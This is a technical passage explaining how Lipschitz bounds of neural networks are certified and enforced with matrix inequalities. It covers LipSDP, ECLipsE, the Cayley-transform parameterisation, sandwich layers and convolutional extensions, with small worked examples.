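Feed two inputs to the network and follow the difference between them. Let $\delta_0$ be the difference between the inputs, $\delta_k$ the difference after the $k$-th activation, and $\delta_L$ the difference between the outputs. Instead of the ordinary length of $\delta_k$, use

$$\|\delta\|_X^2=\delta^\top X\,\delta ,$$

where the gain matrix $X$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, written $X\succeq0$, which means that $\delta^\top X\delta$ is never negative. With $X=I$ this is the ordinary squared length. With $X=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, a change in the first neuron counts for twice as much as an equal change in the second. Off-diagonal entries make the value depend on how neurons move together. For example,

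$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad \|\delta\|_X^2=(\delta_1-\delta_2)^2$$

for a change with entries $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, so a change that moves both neurons by the same amount counts as zero.

Now choose a gain matrix for each boundary between layers and suppose that every layer satisfies

$$\|\delta_k\|_{X_k}^2\le\|\delta_{k-1}\|_{X_{k-1}}^2$$

for every pair of inputs. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, call such a layer incrementally dissipative, a term from control theory. Set $X_0=\rho^2I$ at the input and $X_L=I$ at the output, and add up the inequalities for all layers:

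$$\rho^2\|\delta_0\|_2^2-\|\delta_1\|_{X_1}^2+\|\delta_1\|_{X_1}^2-\dots-\|\delta_L\|_2^2\ge0 .$$

Neighbouring layers share a gain matrix, so every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. This leaves $\|\delta_L\|_2\le\rho\,\|\delta_0\|_2$, so $\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound for the network. The argument does not multiply layer bounds or separately limit the spectral norm of any layer.

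Pauli and colleagues also allow other matrices at the two ends. A different $X_0$ can account for some directions of input change being more likely or more dangerous than others, and a different $X_L$ can give some classes more weight than others. The same proof works for these matrices and for any type of layer that satisfies the inequality.

### One matrix inequality per layer

For a layer with an activation function, the slope restriction supplies what the proof needs. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation changes by $v$ and its output by $\delta$. By the slope restriction, $\delta=dv$ for some $d$ between 0 and 1, so

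$$\delta\,(v-\delta)=d(1-d)\,v^2\ge0 .$$

When an activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, its output changes in the same direction as the pre-activation and by no more than the pre-activation does. Kuang and colleagues show how much this restriction helps, using the example $f(x)=\phi(\mu x)-\phi(\lambda x)$, where $\mu>\lambda>0$. The best general bound is $\mu+\lambda$ if the slopes of $\phi$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but $\mu$ if they lie between 0 and 1. With $\mu=3$ and $\lambda=2$, the restriction lowers the bound from 5 to 3.

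For a whole layer, multiply the inequality for neuron $i$ by a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ and add the results. From here on, $\Lambda$ stands for the diagonal matrix of these weights. The pre-activations change by $W_k\delta_{k-1}$, so

$$2\,\delta_k^\top\Lambda\,(W_k\delta_{k-1}-\delta_k)\ge0 .$$

This holds for every choice of weights, so one can pick whichever weights give the best bound. The condition to check is the linear matrix inequality

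$$\begin{pmatrix}X_{k-1}&-W_k^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_k&2\Lambda-X_k\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

To see why it is enough, stack $\delta_{k-1}$ on top of $\delta_k$ and multiply the matrix by this vector from both sides:

$$\|\delta_{k-1}\|_{X_{k-1}}^2-\|\delta_k\|_{X_k}^2-2\,\delta_k^\top\Lambda\,(W_k\delta_{k-1}-\delta_k)\ge0 .$$

The third term subtracts a quantity that is never negative, so the first two terms must sum to at least zero. This is the inequality the telescoping sum requires.

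The last layer usually has no activation, so $\delta_L=W_L\delta_{L-1}$ and the condition is simply

$$X_{L-1}-W_L^\top W_L\succeq0 .$$

The unknowns are $\rho^2$, the gain matrices and the weights in the $\Lambda$ matrices, with one $\Lambda$ matrix per hidden layer. All of them enter the inequalities linearly, so finding the smallest $\rho^2$ is a semidefinite program. The program is convex, so a solver can approach the global minimum without getting stuck at a worse local one. The same inequalities can also be used to construct network weights that are guaranteed to satisfy them.

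### A network small enough to check by hand

Pauli and colleagues use a network with one input, two tanh neurons and one output to fit the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with biases −1 and 1 for the hidden neurons and −0.5 for the output. Written out, since $\tanh(-t)=-\tanh t$, the network is

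$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5 .$$

Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The slope of $f$ is the difference between the slopes of the two tanh curves. The function is steepest near $x=\pm1.06$, where one curve's slope is close to 1 and the other's is about 0.06, so the true constant is about 0.93.

Try $\rho=1$, $\Lambda=I$ and the smallest gain matrix that the last-layer condition allows:

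$$X_1=W_2^\top W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $2\Lambda-X_1$ has four entries equal to 1, the entries of $-W_1$ are 1 as well, and the matrix for the first layer becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a vector $(a,b,c)$ the quadratic form is $(a+b+c)^2$, which is never negative. The inequality holds, and it certifies a bound of 1.

Now restrict $X_1$ to a multiple of the identity, $X_1=cI$. The last-layer condition requires $c\ge2$, because $W_2^\top W_2$ has largest eigenvalue 2. For the first layer, eliminating the hidden changes (the Schur complement of the matrix) turns the inequality into

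$$\rho^2\ge\frac{\lambda_1^2}{2\lambda_1-c}+\frac{\lambda_2^2}{2\lambda_2-c},\qquad 2\lambda_i>c .$$

Each fraction is smallest at $\lambda_i=c$, where it equals $c$. So $\rho^2\ge2c\ge4$, and the best bound is 2 again. The improvement from 2 to 1 came entirely from letting $X_1$ vary across directions.

The hidden layer shows why the bound improves. Both neurons have the same incoming weight, so if the input changes by at most 1, they move in the same direction, each by at most 1. The possible changes $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ therefore lie in two unit squares, one with both entries positive and one with both negative. The smallest circle around the origin that contains these squares has radius $\sqrt2$. It also contains the point $(-1,1)$, where the neurons move in opposite directions, and $W_2$ turns that impossible change into an output change of 2. The matrix $X_1$ instead describes a strip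 along the diagonal, $|\delta_1-\delta_2|\le1$, which contains both squares but not $(-1,1)$. No point in the strip changes the output by more than 1.

In general, the changes $\delta$ that satisfy $\delta^\top X\delta\le1$ form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The ellipse is a circle when $X$ is a multiple of the identity, and the strip is the limit of an ellipse stretched ever longer in one direction. Pauli and colleagues draw the ellipses and circles for a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Their Lipschitz bound is 1 with ellipses and almost 2 with circles.

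### Diagonal gain matrices and the rescaled product

Diagonal gain matrices are an intermediate case between multiples of the identity and arbitrary gain matrices. They give the neurons different weights but ignore how neurons change together. The resulting bound is the product bound after the best diagonal rescaling, described earlier.

Let $X_k$ be diagonal with positive entries $x_i$. Eliminating $\delta_k$ from the layer inequality leaves

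$$X_{k-1}\succeq W_k^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i^2}{2\lambda_i-x_i}\right)W_k .$$

Since $(\lambda_i-x_i)^2\ge0$, each fraction is at least $x_i$, and it equals $x_i$ when $\lambda_i=x_i$. The best choice is therefore $\Lambda=X_k$, and the layer condition reduces to

$$X_{k-1}\succeq W_k^\top X_kW_k .$$

Put $S_k=X_k^{-1/2}$, which is again a positive diagonal matrix. The conditions, from the last layer to the first, now take the form of bounds on norms:

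$$\|W_LS_{L-1}\|_2\le1,$$
$$\|S_k^{-1}W_kS_{k-1}\|_2\le1\quad(1<k<L),$$
$$\|S_1^{-1}W_1\|_2\le\rho .$$

Multiplying them shows that $\rho$ is at least the product of the norms of the rescaled matrices, so diagonal gains can't give a tighter bound than the best rescaling.

They can match it, too. Take any rescaling and let $n_k$ be the norm of the $k$-th rescaled matrix. The diagonal matrix

$$X_k=(n_L\,n_{L-1}\cdots n_{k+1})^2\,S_k^{-2}$$

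satisfies every condition, with $\rho=n_L\cdots n_1$. The two bounds are therefore equal. If every $X_k$ is a multiple of the identity, the same calculation allows only one scale factor per layer, which cancels in the product and leaves the plain product bound.

Because of this equality, the best rescaling can be found by solving a semidefinite program, which is convex, instead of minimising a product of norms directly. The equality also shows that diagonal gains can do no better than rescaling, so any further improvement must come from the off-diagonal entries. In the cosine network, diagonal gains give a bound of 2, the same as multiples of the identity, because the two neurons already have equal weights and rescaling can't help. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, needs a diagonal gain matrix after it, so off-diagonal entries can't be used there.

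With $K$ again the largest Jacobian norm over all slopes between 0 and 1, the bounds fall into one order:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le K\le\rho_{\text{full}}\le\rho_{\text{diagonal}}\le\prod_k\|W_k\|_2 .$$

The subscripts indicate which gain matrices are allowed. The inequality $K\le\rho_{\text{full}}$ holds because the proof uses only the slope restriction on each activation. The proof still holds if each activation is replaced by a straight line with any slope between 0 and 1, so the certified number also bounds the Lipschitz constant of every such linear network.

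### How much each step gains on a trained network

We can compare the three kinds of gain matrix on trained weights using the MNIST classifier on which Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling. To find the best rescaling, they minimised the squared product over the logarithms of 200 scale factors, one per hidden neuron, with a standard quasi-Newton optimiser. The bound for full matrices comes from ECLipsE.

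| Gain matrices | Resulting bound | Cosine network | MNIST classifier | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of the identity | Product bound | 2 | 26.78 | – |
| Diagonal | Product after rescaling | 2 | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| Full | Semidefinite bound | 1 | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling closes slightly more than half of the difference between the product and semidefinite bounds. But certified radii depend on ratios, and by that measure the two steps contribute almost equally. Rescaling reduces the bound by a factor of 1.22, and the off-diagonal entries reduce it by a further factor of 1.23. Neither 21.94 nor 17.88 is necessarily the best value of its kind, because a numerical search may stop early and a layer-by-layer method can miss the joint optimum. The comparison also covers only one small network. On the cosine network, rescaling does not improve the bound, and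 the off-diagonal entries halve it.

### LipSDP

The semidefinite approach to Lipschitz bounds on this pattern comes from Fazlyab and colleagues, who called their method LipSDP. They did not use gain matrices between layers. Their condition is a single large matrix inequality for the whole network, which for three weight matrices and slopes between 0 and 1 is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\rho^2I&-W_1^\top\Lambda_1&0\\-\Lambda_1W_1&2\Lambda_1&-W_2^\top\Lambda_2\\0&-\Lambda_2W_2&2\Lambda_2-W_3^\top W_3\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

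This is the sum of the layer inequalities. Layer 1 contributes $2\Lambda_1-X_1$ to the middle block and layer 2 contributes $X_1$, so the gain matrix cancels. In the other direction, one can recover gain matrices from the large inequality by eliminating one block after another. If the matrices involved are invertible, this means setting

$$X_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kX_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k ,$$

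starting from $X_0=\rho^2I$. Splitting the problem into layers therefore costs no accuracy, as long as one still chooses all the $\Lambda_k$ together.

Fazlyab and colleagues offered several versions with different numbers of weights. The version with the fewest has one weight per layer, which makes each $\Lambda_k$ a multiple of the identity. This can loosen the bound. The earlier network with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ has a true constant of 1 and a product bound of 100. With one weight for the layer, the best certified bound is about 50. With one weight per neuron, $\Lambda=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,100)$ certifies a bound of exactly 1. Kuang and colleagues explain the difference in general terms. Rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change the bound when each neuron has its own weight, because the weights can absorb the scale factors, which a single weight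 per layer can't do.

The most elaborate version also had weights for pairs of neurons, and it contained an error. For a network with 200 hidden neurons it adds 19,900 weights to the 200 individual ones. Fazlyab and colleagues reasoned that all neurons apply the same curve, so the slope restriction should also hold for the difference between two neurons:

$$(\delta_i-\delta_j)\big((v_i-v_j)-(\delta_i-\delta_j)\big)\ge0 .$$

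Two ReLU neurons give a counterexample to this when the pre-activation of one rises from 1 to 2 and that of the other from −2 to −1. Both change by 1, so $v_i-v_j=0$. The first output changes by 1 and the second does not change, so the left side is −1. Pauli and colleagues report that this part of LipSDP is incorrect and credit the correction to a 2021 paper by Pauli and co-workers.

The cosine network shows how badly the pairwise weights can go wrong. Put a weight of ½ on the pair and no weight on either neuron alone, so that the matrix

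$$T=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

takes the place of $\Lambda$. Then $TW_1=0$ and $2T-W_2^\top W_2=0$, and the inequality holds for every positive $\rho$, however small. The method would certify a constant of practically zero for a network whose true constant is 0.93. Fazlyab and colleagues noted that the version with all pairwise weights gave bounds almost equal to a simple lower bound. Since those weights can push the result below the true constant, the agreement is no evidence that the bounds were tight. The versions with one weight per neuron or per layer don't depend on the faulty step, and their bounds are valid.

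### Faster methods

The large inequality has one row for each network input and hidden neuron. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but far less scalable than the product of matrix norms, even after several attempts to speed it up.

ECLipsE gets around the size of the problem by working through the network from the input. It sets $X_0=I$, chooses $\Lambda_1$ by solving a small semidefinite program, computes $X_1$ from the recursion above, and then does the same for the next layer. After the last activation it finds the smallest $\rho^2$ for which

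$$\rho^2X_{L-1}\succeq W_L^\top W_L .$$

LipSDP can choose any set of weights that ECLipsE can, so ECLipsE's bound is never lower than LipSDP's, apart from numerical error. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) says that ECLipsE's bound is nearly as low in experiments. Kuang and colleagues expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE on their MNIST classifier, but they don't give a measured time for LipSDP.

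The choice of $\Lambda_k$ doesn't have to involve an optimisation at all. A simple formula is

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\|W_kX_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2}\,I ,$$

which makes the smallest eigenvalue of $X_k$ as large as a multiple of the identity allows. The result is never worse than the product bound, because at each layer this smallest eigenvalue shrinks by at most a factor of $\|W_k\|_2^2$. For the cosine network, the formula gives $\Lambda_1=\tfrac12I$ and a bound of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, compared with 1 for the best weights and 2 for the product. ECLipsE-Fast, a variant of ECLipsE, also computes $\Lambda_k$ in closed form. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* reports that later variants with different closed-form rules often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast.

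Another inexpensive method uses the slope restriction without any matrix inequality. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) splits each activation into a straight line and a remainder, a step known as a loop transformation, and places the resulting bounds between the product bound and LipSDP. For slopes between 0 and 1, write $\phi(t)=\tfrac12t+\psi(t)$. The slopes of $\psi$ lie between −½ and ½, so its Lipschitz constant is only ½. For a network with one hidden layer, adding the contributions of the two parts gives

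$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|_2+\tfrac12\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2 .$$

In the cosine network, $W_2W_1=0$ and the formula gives 1, which matches the full semidefinite program. For $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$, the formula gives 21, while rescaling alone gives the true constant, 17. Unlike rescaling, the formula uses the signs of the weights, but it does not correct a poor choice of scales.

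### Slack that the inequalities leave

None of these inequalities contains a bias, so they cannot remove the slack that depends on biases. If the two hidden biases of the cosine network change from −1 and 1 to −0.005 and 0.005, the two tanh curves almost coincide, and their difference has a steepest slope of about 0.0077. The full semidefinite program still gives a bound of 1, about 130 times the true value. Moving the biases closer together makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so the method's slack has no general limit.

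The same happens with ReLU. For the network of 100 paired neurons, choosing $\Lambda=50I$ gives a certified bound of 50, the lowest valid bound that uses only the weights, but the true constant with equal biases is 0. Kuang and colleagues note that such excess can arise in each layer and grow exponentially with depth.

Biases aren't the only source of slack. The inequalities can also exceed $K$, the worst case over all slopes. Let

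$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1^\top x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2^\top x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_3^\top x),$$

where $a_1,a_2,a_3$ are unit vectors in the plane at angles of 120° to each other. One of the vectors alone has length 1, the sum of any two also has length 1, and all three add up to zero. So $K=1$, and this is also the true constant. By symmetry the best $\Lambda$ is a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity. The condition on the hidden layer requires $\lambda\ge1.5$, and the smallest certified value is $\rho=\sqrt{9/8}\approx1.06$.

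More neurons make the excess larger. For a sum of $n$ ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are unit vectors spread evenly over all directions of a $d$-dimensional space, the same calculation gives a certified bound of $n/(2\sqrt d)$. When $n$ and $d$ are large, the true constant is close to $n/\sqrt{2\pi d}$, because at any input about half of the neurons are active and their weight vectors partly cancel. The ratio of the two is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so the certified bound is about 25% too high, even though the network has only one hidden layer and no biases.

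Computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no fast method can remove all slack from the bound on every network unless P = NP. For networks with a single input, the proof in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* encodes MAX-2SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that as many two-part conditions as possible hold.

Limiting the inputs to a known range brings the biases back in. If a neuron's slope always lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on that range, it satisfies the more general inequality

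$$(\delta-\alpha v)(\delta-\beta v)\le0 ,$$

and the matrix inequalities have a corresponding form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) starts, as *RecurJac* does, from a range for every pre-activation, which depends on the biases, and then computes how steep the activation can be on each of these ranges. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows separate slope limits for every neuron within a layer-by-layer calculation.

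For the cosine network with inputs between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, both tanh slopes stay between 0.023 and 1. The certified bound drops from 1 to 0.977, while the true constant remains 0.93. For the 100 paired ReLU neurons with all biases equal to 1, the bound falls from 50 to the correct value of 0 if every input is above −1, because all the neurons are then on. If the range extends even slightly below −1, every neuron may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the bound returns to 50.

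*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses such restrictions outside image classification. It applies the semidefinite bound to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid, and narrows the slope limits because the general bound may be loose. The resulting bound holds only for inputs in the chosen range.

Alternatively, a longer computation can reduce some of the slack that biases and unreachable states cause. Kuang and colleagues cite one such method, from *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026), which wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program.

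## Building the bound into the weights

Certification starts from trained weights and looks for the smallest bound they satisfy. Training usually requires fixing the bound $\rho$ first and then searching only among weights that meet it. Early methods corrected or penalised the weights at every training step. Newer methods compute the weights from free parameters, using a formula that ensures the weights always satisfy the matrix inequalities, so gradient descent can adjust the free parameters without constraints.

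### Why projections and barriers are slow

Limiting the product bound during training takes little computation. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) rescales the weights after an ordinary optimiser step so that the product bound meets the limit. Multiplying a matrix by a positive factor multiplies its norm by the same factor, so finding the right scale requires no search. An optional penalty for exceeding the limit keeps the corrections small and rare.

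The matrix inequalities are harder to enforce, because the weights that satisfy them at a given $\rho$ don't form a convex set. For example, the single tanh neuron $f(x)=w_2\tanh(w_1x)$ has Lipschitz constant $|w_1w_2|$. The weights $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both give a constant of 1, but their midpoint, $(5.05,\,5.05)$, gives 25.5.

*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) describes a substitution that restores convexity. The weights of a hidden layer enter the inequality only through the product $\Lambda W$, so one can treat $\Lambda W$ as a single unknown and recover $W$ afterwards. In the example, one network meets the inequality with $\Lambda=0.01$ and the other with $\Lambda=100$. The network halfway between them in the new unknowns has weights of about 0.101 and 5.05 and a Lipschitz constant of only 0.51.

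The set of permitted weights is now convex, but training still has to keep the weights inside it. One way is to project after a step, replacing the weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the inequality. Each projection requires solving a semidefinite program. The other way is to add a barrier to the loss, a term that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the permitted set. Computing its gradient requires inverting a matrix with a row for every input, hidden neuron and output. Wang and Manchester write that *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) used projections and that a method for recurrent networks from the same year used barriers. They say that either approach becomes a major bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons.

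### The Cayley transform

A direct parameterisation is a differentiable map from parameters that can take any real values to weights that satisfy the inequalities, so training needs no explicit constraint. Wang and Manchester gave such a map for deep fully connected networks, and Pauli and colleagues use it for the fully connected layers in LipKernel.

Consider a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ neurons. Its free parameters are an $n\times n$ matrix $Y$, an $m\times n$ matrix $Z$, the biases, and $n$ numbers whose exponentials form a positive diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. The first step is the Cayley transform:

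$$M=Y-Y^\top+Z^\top Z,$$
$$U=(I+M)^{-1}(I-M),\qquad V=2Z(I+M)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists, because the symmetric part of $I+M$ is $I+Z^\top Z$, whose eigenvalues are all at least 1. For every choice of $Y$ and $Z$, the two results satisfy

$$U^\top U+V^\top V=I .$$

To check this, multiply both sides by $(I+M)^\top$ from the left and by $I+M$ from the right. Since $I+M$ and $I-M$ commute, the claim becomes

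$$(I-M)^\top(I-M)+4Z^\top Z=(I+M)^\top(I+M).$$

The two products differ by $2(M+M^\top)$. In $M+M^\top$ the part with $Y$ cancels and $2Z^\top Z$ remains, so the difference is exactly $4Z^\top Z$.

For one input and one neuron, $Y$ drops out and the formulas reduce to

$$U=\frac{1-z^2}{1+z^2},\qquad V=\frac{2z}{1+z^2},$$

which is a point on the unit circle for every real $z$. With $z=\tfrac12$ the point is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The optimiser can move $z$ freely and the point stays on the circle.

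### From the transform to the weights

The second step turns $U$ and $V$ into weights. Write each gain matrix as $X_k=L_k^\top L_k$, starting with $L_0=\rho I$ at the input. Layer $k$ uses the factor $L_{k-1}$ from the layer before it, and computes its own weights and the factor for the next layer:

$$W_k=\sqrt2\,\Gamma^{-1}V^\top L_{k-1},\qquad L_k=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma .$$

These choices satisfy the layer inequality with $\Lambda=\Gamma^2$. The lower right block is

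$$2\Lambda-X_k=2\Gamma(I-U^\top U)\Gamma=2\Gamma V^\top V\Gamma ,$$

and the lower left block is $-\Lambda W_k=-\sqrt2\,\Gamma V^\top L_{k-1}$. For a vector with parts $a$ and $b$, the quadratic form of the whole matrix is therefore

$$\|L_{k-1}a-\sqrt2\,V\Gamma b\|_2^2 ,$$

which is never negative. The last layer has no activation, so its formula is simply $W_L=V^\top L_{L-1}$. Its condition holds because no matrix $V$ from the Cayley transform has a norm above 1.

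The equation $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$ couples a layer's weights to those of the next layer. A large $V$ gives a layer large incoming weights, but it also makes $U$ small in the same directions, so the next layer can respond only weakly to them. With a single hidden neuron, the incoming weight is $\sqrt2\,\rho V/\Gamma$ and the outgoing weight is at most $\sqrt2\,U\Gamma$ in size. Their product is at most $2\rho\,|UV|$, which never exceeds $\rho$ because $U^2+V^2=1$.

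A small network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output shows the effect on the norms. Let $\rho=1$ and $\Gamma=I$. Set $Z=(\tfrac13\;\;1)$, and let $Y$ have the entry $\tfrac13$ in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. The Cayley transform gives

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first weight matrix is $W_1=\sqrt2\,(0.6,\;0.8)^\top$. If the last layer's own $V$ is the column $(1,0)^\top$, the second weight matrix is $W_2=\sqrt2\,(0.8\;\;{-0.6})$. Both have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2, while the construction guarantees a bound of 1. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the slopes of the two activations, the slope of the network is

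$$2\cdot0.48\,d_1-2\cdot0.48\,d_2=0.96\,(d_1-d_2),$$

so it can never be steeper than 0.96. A training scheme that keeps every matrix at norm 1 or below would exclude these weights.

The remaining 4% comes from the choice $\Gamma=I$. Solving the semidefinite program for the finished weights, with $\Lambda$ free, would certify a bound of 0.96. The prescribed $\rho$ is always a valid bound for the trained network, but it may not be the smallest one provable from the same inequalities.

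The formula requires inverting one matrix per layer at each training step, and that matrix has as many rows as the layer has neurons. On CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester trained a network with 3 million parameters at 19 seconds per pass through the data. A network of the same size with orthogonal layers, which keep every norm at 1, took 20 seconds. Because $M$ is linear in $Y$ but quadratic in $Z$, they also rescale both matrices to a fixed magnitude and train the two magnitudes as separate parameters.

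### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester also present their construction as a new type of layer. Let $z_k$ be the output of the $k$-th activation and put $h_k=L_kz_k$. In terms of these new variables, a hidden layer is

$$h_k=\sqrt2\,U_k\Gamma_k\,\phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Gamma_k^{-1}V_k^\top h_{k-1}+b_k\big).$$

This is called a sandwich layer because the activation sits between two matrices. The change of variables turns length measured with the gain matrix $X_k$ into ordinary Euclidean length, since $\|L_k\delta\|_2^2=\delta^\top X_k\delta$. Every sandwich layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

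That sounds like the layer-wise norm constraint, but the layers begin and end in different places. An ordinary layer consists of a whole weight matrix and the activation after it. A sandwich layer contains the second half of one weight matrix, the activation, and the first half of the next weight matrix. Multiplying the adjoining halves together gives the ordinary weights,

$$W_k=2\,\Gamma_k^{-1}V_k^\top U_{k-1}\Gamma_{k-1},$$

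whose norm can exceed 1.

Pauli and colleagues call their method a layer-wise parameterisation, which can cause the same confusion. The name means that the weights are computed one layer at a time, and each layer needs only $L_{k-1}$ from its predecessor. The layers are still not independent, because neighbours share a gain matrix. In the small network above, suppose a training step changes only the first layer's parameters, so that $V$ becomes $(0.8\;\;0.6)$ and the first row of $U$ becomes $(0.6\;\;{-0.8})$. Then $W_2$ also changes, from $\sqrt2\,(0.8\;\;{-0.6})$ to $\sqrt2\,(0.6\;\;{-0.8})$, although the second layer's own parameters stay the same.

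In deeper networks, the product of the layer norms can be much larger than the bound imposed on the whole network. Wang and Manchester fitted a square wave with a network of eight hidden layers, constrained to have a Lipschitz bound of 1. The product of the trained weight matrices' norms was 65.9. Someone who had only the weights and multiplied their norms would get certified radii about 66 times smaller than those the bound of 1 guarantees.

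The matrix $\Gamma$ rescales each activation curve. A neuron with scale $\gamma$ applies $\gamma\,\phi(t/\gamma+b)$ instead of $\phi(t+b)$, and both have the same range of slopes. For tanh, $\gamma$ changes the height at which the curve levels off. For ReLU, it only rescales the bias, so $\Gamma$ adds no new functions, though it may still affect training.

### What the completeness theorem covers

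A formula that produces only weights meeting the Lipschitz bound might still miss many that meet it. Wang and Manchester prove that, for a fully connected network, their formula's free parameters can produce every set of weights that satisfies LipSDP's inequality at a given $\rho$, with one entry per neuron in $\Lambda$, and no others.

The proof runs the construction backwards. Take weights and matrices $\Lambda_k$ that satisfy the inequality, and start from $L_0=\rho I$. At each layer set

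$$\Gamma=\Lambda_k^{1/2},\qquad V^\top=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Gamma W_kL_{k-1}^{-1}.$$

The inequality guarantees that $I-V^\top V$ is positive semidefinite, so it has a factor $U$ with $U^\top U=I-V^\top V$. The step then repeats with $L_k=\sqrt2\,U\Gamma$. If $L_{k-1}$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. $Y$ and $Z$ can then be found from $U$ and $V$ unless $U$ has an eigenvalue of −1, just as $(-1,0)$ is the only point on the circle that no $z$ reaches. Multiplying $U$ from the left by a suitable orthogonal matrix avoids this eigenvalue and leaves $U^\top U$, and hence the gain matrix, unchanged.

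At $\rho=1$, the new set contains every network whose weight matrices all have norm 1 or less, since these networks satisfy the inequalities with $\Lambda_k=X_k=I$. The small example shows that the set also contains networks with a weight matrix of norm greater than 1, so it is strictly larger.

The theorem leaves out some networks whose true Lipschitz constant is at most $\rho$. At $\rho=1$ it excludes the three ReLU neurons with weight vectors at 120°, because the inequalities certify only a bound of 1.06 for them. The designer would have to allow 1.06 or shrink the weights by 6%. The excluded set can be much larger when biases matter. The cosine network with nearly equal biases has a true constant far below its semidefinite bound of 1, yet the parameterisation excludes its weights for every $\rho$ below 1. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best of the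 permitted weights.

### Convolutions in the Fourier domain

The fully connected formula also applies in principle to a convolution written as a matrix, but that matrix is very large. For a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel), it has 65,536 rows, and the Cayley transform would have to invert a matrix of that size. The resulting matrix would also lose the repeating pattern of a small kernel unless the method were designed to preserve it.

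Wang and Manchester use the Fourier transform, following earlier work by Trockman and Kolter on orthogonal convolutions. They assume circular padding, so a kernel sliding past the right edge of the image continues at the left edge. The Fourier transform then splits the large matrix into many small ones, one for each spatial frequency, and they can apply the Cayley transform to each separately. For real-valued images, about half the frequencies repeat the information in the other half. A 32-by-32 image with 64 channels therefore needs 544 inverses of complex 64-by-64 matrices, which a graphics processor can compute in parallel.

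The trained layer still takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Each sandwich convolution transforms the image to the frequency domain, applies the first set of small matrices, transforms back to apply the activation, then does the same with the second set, so each layer needs two forward and two inverse Fourier transforms. The layer can also be converted back into an ordinary convolution, but the inverse in the Cayley transform generally spreads the kernel over the whole image.

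### Convolutions with a memory

LipKernel avoids the Fourier transform by describing a convolution as a process with a memory. For a one-dimensional signal $u$ and a kernel with entries $K_0,\dots,K_r$, the output at position $i$ is

$$K_0u_i+K_1u_{i-1}+\dots+K_ru_{i-r}+b .$$

Let the state $x_i$ be the list of the last $r$ inputs. Then

$$x_{i+1}=Ax_i+Bu_i,\qquad v_i=Cx_i+Du_i+b .$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain only zeros and ones. They move the newest input into the memory and drop the oldest. All kernel entries are in $C$ and $D$.

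The layer inequality gains one more unknown, a positive definite matrix $P$ that measures the change stored in the memory. Let $\delta^{x}_i$, $\delta^{u}_i$ and $\delta^{y}_i$ be the differences between two runs in state, input and activation output. The inequality ensures that at every position

$$\|\delta^{u}_i\|_{X_{k-1}}^2-\|\delta^{y}_i\|_{X_k}^2\ge\|\delta^{x}_{i+1}\|_P^2-\|\delta^{x}_i\|_P^2 .$$

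Summing this along the signal cancels the stored terms one after another, just as the gain matrices cancel from layer to layer. The memory starts empty, which corresponds to zero padding, so the sum on the right is never negative. The size of the matrix inequality depends on the kernel and the number of channels but not on the length of the signal.

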